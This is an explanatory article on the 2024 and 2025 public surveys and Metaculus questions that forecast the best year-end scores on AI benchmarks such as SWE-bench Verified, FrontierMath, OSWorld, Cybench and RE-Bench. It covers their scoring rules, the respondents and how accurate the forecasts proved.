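# Public surveys forecasting year-end AI benchmark scores for 2024 and 2025

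## The five benchmarks and what it means to forecast them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Some consist of exam-style questions and others of jobs to do on a computer. Developers commonly publish the scores when they release a new model. In late 2024 AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, opened an online survey in which anyone could predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. A second survey, a year later, covered the end of 2026. Both surveys tested whether people who follow AI can predict a year ahead how high the scores will go.

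In its analysis of the first survey, the research group Epoch AI remarked that many people say AI progress is fast, but few say exactly how fast or whether anyone predicted it. A forecast of a particular score on a particular date has the advantage that its error can be measured, but what a ten-point error means depends a good deal on the benchmark.

### What the benchmarks contain

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, created RE-Bench to measure skill at AI research. It has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, each of which starts with working code and is to improve the result as far as possible. One is to make a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) faster, and another is to produce a better fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

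The raw results come in units that nobody can add up. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, AI Digest's mid-year report on its survey, count two tasks that measure running time, three that measure loss (how wrong a model's predictions are, so lower is better) and two that measure a win rate. METR therefore rescales each task so that the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting code reaches a loss of 3.0 and the reference solution a loss of 2.0. An AI system that gets the loss down to 2.25 has covered three quarters of the distance:

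(3.0 − 2.25) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.75

A system that reached 1.8 would score 1.2, because it beat the reference. The benchmark score is the average over the seven tasks. If our system scored 0.75 on this task and 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.65, 0.4 and 0 on the other six, its benchmark score would be 0.70. You couldn't tell from that average that it beat the engineer on one task and scored 0 on another.

METR also gave the tasks to skilled machine-learning engineers. With eight hours, the median engineer scored 0.66 and an engineer at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. With two hours, the scores were only 0.05 and 0.20, so a claim that AI has reached "human level" on RE-Bench means little without a time limit.

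SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary software repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. Each problem starts from an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase, 438,000 lines on average, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. Automated tests that the system never sees then check that the edit resolves the issue and that whatever worked before still works.

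Many of the original problems were unfair, because the issue description was too vague or the tests required details that no reader of the issue could have guessed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the problems, with three people on each. The screening removed 68.3% of them, and OpenAI drew the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. In one of the remaining problems, the function kernS in the algebra library SymPy crashes when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). A fix passes if the function returns the expression properly. The score is the percentage of the 500 issues that a system resolves. There is no measured human score, but OpenAI expected a typical engineer to score below 100%. Its annotators judged that 196 of the issues would take a developer under fifteen minutes and 45 would take more than an hour.

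*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) takes 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists attack deliberately vulnerable software to recover a secret string, the flag. One task, MOTP, presents a login page protected by one-time passwords. Its files contain the username and password (both are "admin"), and the code that checks the one-time password compares values too loosely, so an attacker can pass the check by sending a true/false value where the program expects a number. A system gets 1 for submitting the right flag and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the share of the 40 tasks solved without hints.

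Binksmith and colleagues put the human reference score for Cybench at 100% because every task was solved by at least one human team in competition. This standard is generous, since it pools the successes of many teams and includes tasks that took a long time. The fastest team on each task took anywhere from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

OSWorld tests whether an AI system can use a desktop computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks involving software such as web browsers, spreadsheets, email and image editors. One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has left in the browser. The system receives screenshots or a text description of the screen, and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes. When it reports that it has finished, a script written for that task checks the result, in this case by reading the browser's cookie data to see whether Amazon's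 entries are gone. Thirty of the tasks are impossible because they require features the software lacks, and the correct response is to say so. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. Scores are again percentages.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath as a set of hundreds of unpublished math problems by more than 60 mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). In one sample problem, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure of irreducible components, roughly the pieces that do not factor further. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that the problems he saw "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Each answer is a large whole number, a matrix or something else that a program can check, and the problem writers aimed for less than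 a 1% chance of a lucky guess. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly.

People who answered the survey for the end of 2025 had only testimony like this to go on, since the first human scores came later. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which eight teams of mathematics undergraduates and specialists had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The problems were harder overall than those in the full benchmark. After adjusting for this, the author estimated a human baseline of 30% to 50%, but acknowledged that the adjustment might not be sound.

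### What a forecast consists of

Nadia, an imaginary respondent, is forecasting an imaginary benchmark on which the best system scores 30% today. Her central estimate for the best score on 31 December is 50%. She is also 80% sure that the score will be between 38% and 70%, which is her 80% credible interval. A credible interval need not be symmetrical, and hers extends further upward because one surprising release could raise the score a lot.

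Four other people give central estimates of 35%, 45%, 60% and 95%. The median forecast is the middle of the five, Nadia's 50%. The mean is 57% because the 95% estimate pulls it up, but the median would still be 50% if that estimate were 99%. This matters because surveys that anyone can join attract some wild answers.

In January the organisers review the published results, decide which ones qualify, and rule that the best score was 66%. This ruling is called the resolution. Nadia's central estimate was off by 16 points, but her interval contained the actual score.

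One question cannot show whether Nadia was well calibrated, because calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often she is right. Over many questions, about four in five of her 80% intervals should contain the true value. If only half do, she is overconfident, and if they all do, her intervals are probably too wide. Five benchmarks are still too few to judge this well, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 26% chance of capturing three or fewer of the five answers with 80% intervals, assuming the answers were independent. They are not fully independent, because scores on these benchmarks tend to rise and fall together across models, as Epoch AI notes. One unexpectedly strong system can therefore spoil several forecasts at once.

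### The best score as a reported maximum

The best score on a benchmark is a maximum, unlike a vote share, which is an average over many people. If six developers each have a one in four chance of releasing a system that scores above 80% this year, any single one will probably fail. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%, if their efforts are independent. Someone who predicts the best score by considering how a typical developer will do will therefore guess too low.

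The best score also cannot fall as long as the tasks and the counting rules stay the same, so the score on the day of the forecast is the minimum for year-end. It rises in jumps, some of them very large. The best known result on FrontierMath went from 2% to a reported 24% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

The maximum is taken across scaffolds as well as models. An AI model needs a scaffold, the surrounding program that passes it files, runs its commands and controls when it stops. OpenAI reports that on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. According to SWE-bench, the official leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified includes everything from simple loops around a model to systems that make several attempts and review them.

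Extra attempts can raise a score considerably. Pass@1 allows one attempt per task, while pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* cites some evidence that the share of problems solved at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, which would mean that each doubling adds about the same number of points. Repeated attempts make sense on RE-Bench, where a researcher can measure each result and keep the best one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.61, the top score at the end of 2024, was the best of 128 half-hour tries. The survey accepted only pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified because a programmer fixing a real bug has no hidden answer key for choosing among attempts.

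A benchmark score also depends on who runs the test and publishes the result. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for its model o3-mini, while Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, got 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's possible reasons, including a stronger scaffold at OpenAI, more computing time per problem and a different set of problems. The gap was smaller for o3, for which OpenAI reported about 25% and Epoch AI got 18.7%. An outside forecaster therefore has to guess whose score will count. Besiroglu and colleagues disclose in a conflict of interest statement that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and had access to the solutions of all but 50. This does not show that OpenAI's scores were inflated.

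Cybench scores vary in the same way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), in which a developer assesses its own model, reports pass@10 on all 40 tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 tasks, allows three submissions on each and averages three runs. Both results would be called Cybench scores. Survey organisers are also sometimes unaware of existing results. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, and learned only later that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

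Even the set of tasks can change during the year. In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers at XLANG fixed more than 300 problems with the benchmark. The *OSWorld* project page allows evaluators to leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, so some scores cover 361 tasks and others 369. By Epoch AI's count, about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, and these tasks can get easier or harder when a site's design changes.

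A benchmark becomes saturated when scores bunch so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. The human reference score gives forecasters a poor idea of where this happens. The students scored 72.4% on OSWorld, but the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers the revised version of the benchmark, was 90.2% in August 2026. On RE-Bench, the estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 depending on the task, and averages 1.82.

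Faulty tasks can put the highest achievable score below 100% on the benchmarks scored in percentages. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* found serious errors in about 10% of that benchmark's tasks. An early check of FrontierMath suggested that 1 problem in 20 needed correction, but the revision Epoch AI released in June 2026, described in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board, apparently because systems had been losing marks for correct mathematics. Forecasters in 2024 could not have allowed for this revision.

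Of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified has the least certain maximum achievable score. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had often failed, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of the 82 were solvable without having seen the solutions, the maximum legitimate score would be near 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. A forecast of 95% would therefore have been partly a prediction about how many of the solutions models had already seen.

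## Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2024

Much of the evidence on how well crowds forecast benchmark scores comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and quantities. For questions about quantities, each forecaster assigns probabilities across the possible answers. Metaculus combines these forecasts into one community forecast and displays its median. By the start of 2024, there was some reason to think that such crowds underestimated benchmark scores.

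### Metaculus forecasts before 2024

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The questions asked about benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had unambiguous answers, and Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the forecasts' accuracy. The analysis covers the "Metaculus prediction", which combines individual forecasts by a proprietary method and is separate from the community forecast.

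For each question, the author calculated how much of the Metaculus forecast's probability lay below the true answer. Nadia, for instance, gave a central estimate of 50% and an 80% interval of 38% to 70%, so the actual score of 66% fell between the 50th and 90th percentiles of her forecast. A single result is weak evidence of bias, but over many questions the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the crowd is unbiased, and will cluster near 100 if it consistently underestimates progress.

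Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread evenly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The forecasts were too low for progress on benchmarks and too high for the growth of computing power and of the research literature. The economic forecasts were also slightly high, but chance could explain the difference.

This might mean that AI improves on well-defined tests faster than people expect while its effects on the world lag behind. The author had doubts about that reading. The hardware questions were partly about the TOP500, a list of supercomputers that mostly run simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. These objections don't affect the benchmark finding, but it has other weaknesses. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis, and most of the questions came due before or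 very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasters might well have raised their estimates after those releases.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. The analysis used a logarithmic score, on which a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range gets zero. About 70% of the Metaculus predictions scored above zero, and the average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. A group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts did better on an earlier set of questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. They averaged 1.766 with no sign of bias, but only 11 of the resolved questions were numerical.

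Other analyses of Metaculus reached different conclusions. Open Philanthropy mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 questions that found weak signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress too fast. Another, from March 2023, found that Metaculus did worse on some AI questions than on its questions overall. Some critics described its performance on yes-or-no questions as "near chance". Metaculus replied that both the community forecast and the Metaculus prediction had robustly beaten naive baselines, and that the critics' description was accurate only for a small subset of questions or if a Brier score of 0.207 was treated as equivalent to a coin flip. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.)

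### The questions of March 2024

In March 2024 Romeo Dean opened several Metaculus questions on the best benchmark scores before 2025, as part of a series by the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard. According to Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024), the series was inspired by the work of Eli Lifland and offered no prize money. Dean and Lifland later co-wrote AI Digest's analysis of the 2025 survey.

*What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025* (romeodean, 2024) concerns a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who have or are working towards a doctorate in the relevant field get 65% of these right, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with half an hour per question and unrestricted use of the web. *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025* (romeodean, 2024) concerns more than 450 tasks that require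 an AI system to use tools such as web search.

JonasVollmer set out the rules in matching questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Any AI system counted if it worked without human help and somebody had credibly published its score before 1 January 2025. For GPQA, only the Diamond subset counted. The rules allowed any enhancement added after a model's training. For example, the GPQA record on 15 March 2024, 59.5%, came from a majority vote over 32 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. JonasVollmer gives the GAIA record as 32.33%, by a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

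Two more questions covered SWE-bench and WebArena, a set of 812 tasks that AI systems carry out on self-hosted websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The series also included questions about InterCode, a coding benchmark, and about how many of METR's tasks AI systems would complete. Four questions have known outcomes, which are listed below.

| Benchmark | Forecasters | Last community median (%) | Result (%) |
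|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| GAIA | 19 | 65 | 65.12 |
| SWE-bench (unassisted) | 25 | 30.87 | 29.4 |
| WebArena | 13 | 58.34 | 57.1 |

Dean's series used the original SWE-bench, including its unfair problems, so the result looks low beside scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 reached 71.7% on Verified in the same month, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. "Unassisted" means that nobody told the system which files to edit.

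### Early and last-minute forecasts

The last community medians were within a point of the results on average. This accuracy is much less impressive than it would have been in March, because forecasters could change their answers until the questions closed on 31 December, which was also the last day on which a new score could count. Since the best score cannot fall, the record on that day was almost certain to be the answer. Copying the current records that day would have produced more accurate forecasts than the community's on all four questions.

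OpenAI announced the winning GPQA score, 87.7% for o3, on 20 December. The community's 87.6% on the closing day therefore reflected that announcement more than a prediction.

Forecasters on WebArena had even more time to update their answers. Jace AI (2024) announced its record on 8 August, almost five months before the question closed, and Steel.dev's *WebArena* lists the system at 57.14%, which matches the result. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the WebArena benchmark before 2025* (2024), the community nevertheless ended with a quarter of its probability above 67.96%. Some forecasters had probably not returned to the question.

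The lower quartile of the WebArena forecast was 57.03%, just under the result. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark before 2025* (2024) also had a lower quartile close to the result, 29.44% compared with 29.4%. People who know the record and leave some room for a late jump would probably make forecasts like these.

Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) concerned QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts, and closed at the start of January 2025. The community's last median was 80.59%, but the result was 69.7%. An earlier snapshot shows a median of 78.9%, so the forecast had moved further from the result. Perhaps forecasters assumed that a newer model must have done better by then, but nobody had published a qualifying score.

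Open Philanthropy's analysis also used closing forecasts, but that tournament's questions closed well before their answers were known, some about two years before. Its closing forecasts are therefore a different kind of evidence from those on Dean's questions.

The community forecast on 27 March 2024, nine months before the end of the year, is the one to compare with the results of Dean's GPQA and GAIA questions. Metaculus had chosen that date for spot scoring. Its *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* explains that spot scoring counts only the forecast standing at a set moment. Anyone who expected no change in the scores would have missed the GPQA result by 28 points and the GAIA result by 33.

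Nobody seems to have published the 27 March medians alongside the results, and without them it is hard to tell whether the community was still underestimating benchmark scores. If the GPQA median that day was 75%, the community was 12.7 points too low, which would fit the earlier pattern. If it was 90%, the community was 2.3 points too high, and the old bias might have gone. A closing value of 87.6% is compatible with both.

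Few people can have contributed to those early medians. The questions had been open for only three days, and *AI Benchmarks Series* (christian, 2024) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to take part late on 27 March itself.

Metaculus's baseline score, which averages the community's performance over the whole time a question is open, gives an indirect hint of the community's accuracy. As with the logarithmic score, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly scores zero. The community scored 59.1 on SWE-bench and 47.9 on WebArena, so it did better than an even spread over the nine months. An even spread is easy to beat, though, and the winning score on WebArena had been public for about half of that period.

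The Manifold market *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025* covered the assisted version of SWE-bench, in which the system is given the files to edit. The record was 4.8% when the market's author wrote the question. At one point before the market closed, its 20 traders put the chance of a score of at least 20% at 90%, of at least 40% at 46%, and of at least 80% at 16%, which implies a median a little under 40%. The unassisted result of 29.4% doesn't show whether the traders were right, because unassisted systems must also find the correct files.

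### How many people took part

The four questions in the table drew 88 forecasters in total, though some people may have been counted more than once. Other Metaculus questions about the end of 2024 had similarly few forecasters. The QuALITY question had 36, and 44 people answered Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab...* (2024), about whose public model would lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The answer was OpenAI's.

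No survey with hundreds of respondents seems to have asked for benchmark scores at the end of 2024. AI Digest's survey a year later had 421. Open Philanthropy's analysis found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on a question, but it covered questions with 25 to 100 forecasters each, so the finding may not apply to the GAIA and WebArena questions, which had fewer. Groups of 13 or 19 people are also too small for comparing experts with everyone else, or for seeing whether one group updated its forecasts faster after a new release.

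The nearest thing to a large survey was a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The tournament's questions on AI benchmarks were among 38 whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

These forecasters also guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores AI systems later achieved. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the specialists had said 21.4% and the superforecasters 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY.

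The tournament's participants underestimated progress on QuALITY, while the Metaculus community overestimated it. Different scores may have counted for the two questions, which would make the contradiction smaller than it looks. The participants gave their answers in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so their forecasts are not evidence of what people expected at the start of 2024.

The tournament gave some support to using medians. Across the 38 questions, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by roughly one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat a simple continuation of past trends. Many of those questions were about matters such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, where change is slow or the event rarely happens. Extending a trend works better on such questions than on a benchmark where one new model can add 20 points.

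## The survey for the end of 2025: rules, respondents and forecasts

Romeo Dean's Metaculus questions about the end of 2024 drew a few dozen forecasters at most. In the survey for the end of 2025, at least 345 people answered each benchmark question. Dean worked on it with Adam Binksmith, the director of AI Digest, and Eli Lifland, Dean's colleague at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI.

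The three were responding to a debate in late 2024 among people who follow AI. They disagreed about whether progress from scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data, had stalled, and whether artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive soon. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the page where people entered their answers, invited them to "pre-register" their expectations, or record them before the outcome was known.

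### What the organisers asked

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had eleven questions, five of them about benchmarks. Epoch AI connects the choice of topics to an "AI 2027 worldview", named after a scenario that Lifland co-wrote. On this view, AI will automate AI research, which will make AI systems improve much faster and create serious risks. RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are relevant to that concern because they involve a lot of coding. OSWorld and FrontierMath are more debatable choices, but AI researchers do need to operate computers and reason about technical problems.

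Four of the other questions were about OpenAI's ratings of how much harm its models could do. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On the remaining two questions, the median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's revenue times twelve) to grow from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, and the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from under 0.5% to 2%.

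Each benchmark question came with a description of the tasks, some examples, the available human scores and the best AI scores so far. Respondents entered a central estimate and could add an 80% credible interval and their reasons. They could skip any question, and the site saved answers as they went, with no final submission. AI Digest kept individual forecasts private by default, but said it might put good forecasters on a public leaderboard, under a random ID unless they chose to show their names.

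Everything beyond the central estimate was optional, so most respondents left it out. Of the 380 who forecast RE-Bench, 149 (39%) gave a valid interval, as did 127 of the 352 (36%) who forecast OSWorld. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. The survey therefore provides much better evidence of what respondents expected than of their confidence or reasons.

### Which scores would count

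Manifold and Metaculus opened matching questions, and the Manifold versions include rules for which scores count. According to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?*, any AI system counted if it worked "within realistic deployment constraints" and had no unfair advantage over the people who set the human score. Systems could use scaffolds and other aids, but not internet access if the humans had gone without it. The organisers could also adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that the problems were in the model's training data and had substantially raised the score.

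"Realistic" mainly meant that the computing power a system used on a task could cost no more than paying a human to do the task equally well. This limit is much tighter on some benchmarks than on others. The students who took OSWorld needed about two minutes per task, so at an illustrative wage of $30 an hour the limit would be $1 per task. A FrontierMath problem can take a specialist ten hours or more, so at an illustrative $100 an hour the limit could be $1,000 or more.

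The organisers checked the costs on RE-Bench. They accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.61 because its 128 tries cost an estimated $1,300, less than the cost of an engineer's eight hours, which was about $1,500 and produced a median score of 0.66. Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge that hiring stronger engineers might have been a cheaper way to get high human scores.

A system could keep the best of several graded attempts only if the humans had been able to do so. The survey allowed a single graded attempt (pass@1) on SWE-bench Verified, and Manifold's matching questions give the rules for RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath.

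| Benchmark | Best of several graded attempts? | Organisers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Yes | The engineers could also see their scores as they worked |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | Programmers cannot see the hidden tests |
| Cybench | Up to ten | Competition teams can usually submit more than one answer |
| OSWorld | No | The students apparently had one attempt and no access to the scoring |
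| FrontierMath | No | Mathematicians normally have to commit to one answer |

The organisers described the limit of ten on Cybench as a judgement call, since competitions differ and some deduct points for wrong answers. The comparison with human teams is also loose, because a team that submits a wrong flag continues from where it was, whereas pass@10 gives an AI system ten separate runs at the whole task.

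These rules affected both o3 results relevant to the survey. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported OpenAI's figure for o3 on FrontierMath as 25.2%. The organisers recorded 24%, their best guess from comparing estimates of o3's costs with human costs, and marked it as unconfirmed. They did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because they understood it to be the best of five attempts.

Rulings like these involve discretion, and Eli Lifland had much of it. He writes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of the resolutions and chose the scoring method. Some of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project competed under their own names. The project and AI Digest also collaborated with Epoch AI on its analysis of the results, so that analysis was not an outside audit.

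### Who answered

The organisers had 421 unique respondents after filtering the data. AI Digest had promoted the survey on X, through its mailing list and through personal contacts. Some well-known AI researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, published their own forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. Shortly before the deadline, Jonas_ posted *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking readers to take part and to pass the survey on to "AI public intellectuals or discourse influencers". The same appeal appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a popular topic.

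The respondents reached through these channels were rather young and worried. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Roughly 15% of all respondents therefore had more than five years, or about 60 people if everyone answered the background questions, which were also optional.

The organisers asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Half of the respondents named 2030 or earlier, and 90% named 2040 or earlier. Sources disagree on how the survey defined HLMI. Epoch AI defines it as machines that do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and takes this to include robotics. Binksmith and colleagues give the wording as "every cognitive task", which would not require robotics and so makes 2030 a somewhat less extreme answer.

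Three quarters of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI considers this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community. It also suspects the respondents were more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, so the results can't be read as the opinion of AI researchers, let alone of the public. A larger group of volunteers from the same newsletter and forums would probably have had the same slant. The 421 answers also weren't fully independent, since people could look at Cotra's or Wildeford's numbers before entering their own.

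The respondents' slant toward early HLMI probably raised the medians. According to Epoch AI, those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect scores to rise sharply and still think HLMI is decades away. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

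The sample does allow a test of one community's expectations. If people this bullish guess too low, most other people would probably have guessed even lower, but if they guess too high, we learn little about what a more sceptical group would have forecast.

### The five median forecasts

The survey's overall forecast for each benchmark is the median of the respondents' central estimates, with no extra weight for expertise or effort. Cotra's answer, for example, counted as much as one that another respondent called "a naive guess". Epoch AI lists two starting scores for three of the benchmarks because the known results changed while the survey was open.

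| Benchmark | Respondents | Starting score | Starting score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 55% | 71.7% | 88% |
| Cybench | 345 | 35% | 35% | 62% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 2% | 24% | 40% |

None of these medians suggests that respondents expected AI progress to stall. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected the best system to resolve 440 of the 500 issues, up from 275. On Cybench, they expected it to solve about 25 of the 40 tasks, up from 14 (or from 18, if o1's overlooked score of 45% is counted).

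The survey page showed the record on OSWorld rising from 12.24%, scored by GPT-4 in April 2024, to 24.5%, reached by the end of the year by OSCAR, a system built on GPT-4o. The record had doubled in roughly eight months. If it kept gaining points at the same rate for another year, it would reach about 43%. If it kept doubling every eight months, it would reach about 69%. The median forecast was 60%, which is closer to the second figure. A score of 60% would close about three quarters of the gap between the record and the students' 72.4%.

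Respondents disagreed a lot about OSWorld, and Epoch AI traces this to different ideas of what made the tasks hard. Those with high forecasts tended to see the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on interpreting images, a weakness of language models. Epoch AI thinks the second argument is overstated because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time.

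The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 is well above the median engineer's score of 0.66 and a little below the 90th-percentile engineer's 1.22. Respondents who predicted 1.2 or more tended to argue that developers would optimise heavily for such tasks. They also thought that the tasks suited reasoning models and gave quick feedback. Respondents in the middle of the range relied more on past rates of improvement, but reached different answers because they chose different data. Those who predicted less than 0.9 gave little explanation.

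A few RE-Bench forecasts were higher than the estimated maximum of 1.82. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had overlooked the maximum, which appeared only under "more info". But a forecast of 1.9 may have been reasonable, because the estimate assumed a week's work by a human. Binksmith and colleagues put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0, with a good deal of uncertainty.

Forecasters had the least evidence for FrontierMath. Epoch AI had announced it only in November 2024, so there was no trend to extrapolate. According to the survey page, o1-preview would probably do better with more trials, but nothing on the page suggested a jump of more than 20 points within weeks.

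### Forecasts before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, when the survey had been open for almost three weeks and had another month to run. In Lifland's rankings, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, which accidentally made the survey a natural experiment on how forecasters respond to surprising news.

As far as the published figures show, the effect was largest on FrontierMath. OpenAI reported o3's score of 24% within weeks of the earlier responses. Binksmith and colleagues point out that this was already above those respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

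Epoch AI describes the median before o3 as "around 30% below" the final score of 40.7%, and the median after o3 as "around 10% too high". These errors must be in percentage points, so the medians were about 11% and 51%. Relative errors would put them at about 28% and 45%, but a median of 28% before o3 would have been higher than o3's score, which contradicts Binksmith and colleagues.

The o3 result itself accounts for 13 points of this 40-point difference. The best score cannot fall, so anyone who accepted the result had to forecast at least 24%, which is 13 points above the earlier median of 11%. The other 27 points came from a change in expectations about the coming year. The median respondent expected the record to rise by about 9 points (from 2% to 11%) before o3 and by about 27 points (from 24% to 51%) after it.

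Epoch AI concludes that forecasters slightly overreacted to o3, and its analyst admits to having done the same. It was still reasonable to expect faster progress, because such a large jump suggested that training models to reason at length worked unusually well on mathematics and that developers had only begun to exploit it. But the jump could also have been a one-off gain from a new method, with slower progress to follow.

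Manifold's traders were similarly surprised. The site had to replace its original FrontierMath market because, in the words of the new market, "AI has already exceeded expectations in this benchmark". The old market had a separate answer for scores from 3% to 5%, but apparently grouped all scores above 30% together.

The evidence is thinner for the other four benchmarks. Binksmith and colleagues describe the forecasts submitted after the announcement as generally more bullish, but give no medians in their discussion. SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the four on which o3 brought a much higher reported score. The best qualifying score on it also rose that month, from 55% to 62%, so later respondents had two reasons to forecast higher scores. The starting scores on RE-Bench, Cybench and OSWorld hardly changed. If forecasts rose there too, later respondents must either have inferred from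 o3's results elsewhere that it would do well on these tasks or have been a more optimistic group.

The second possibility is a problem for the comparison because mostly different people answered before and after 20 December. The forum appeals went out in the final days and may have attracted readers with shorter timelines than AI Digest's regular audience. Binksmith and colleagues found that most answers were positively correlated, so people with a high forecast on one question tended to have high forecasts on others. A more optimistic group of late respondents would have raised the medians on all five benchmarks, even if o3 had not changed anyone's mind.

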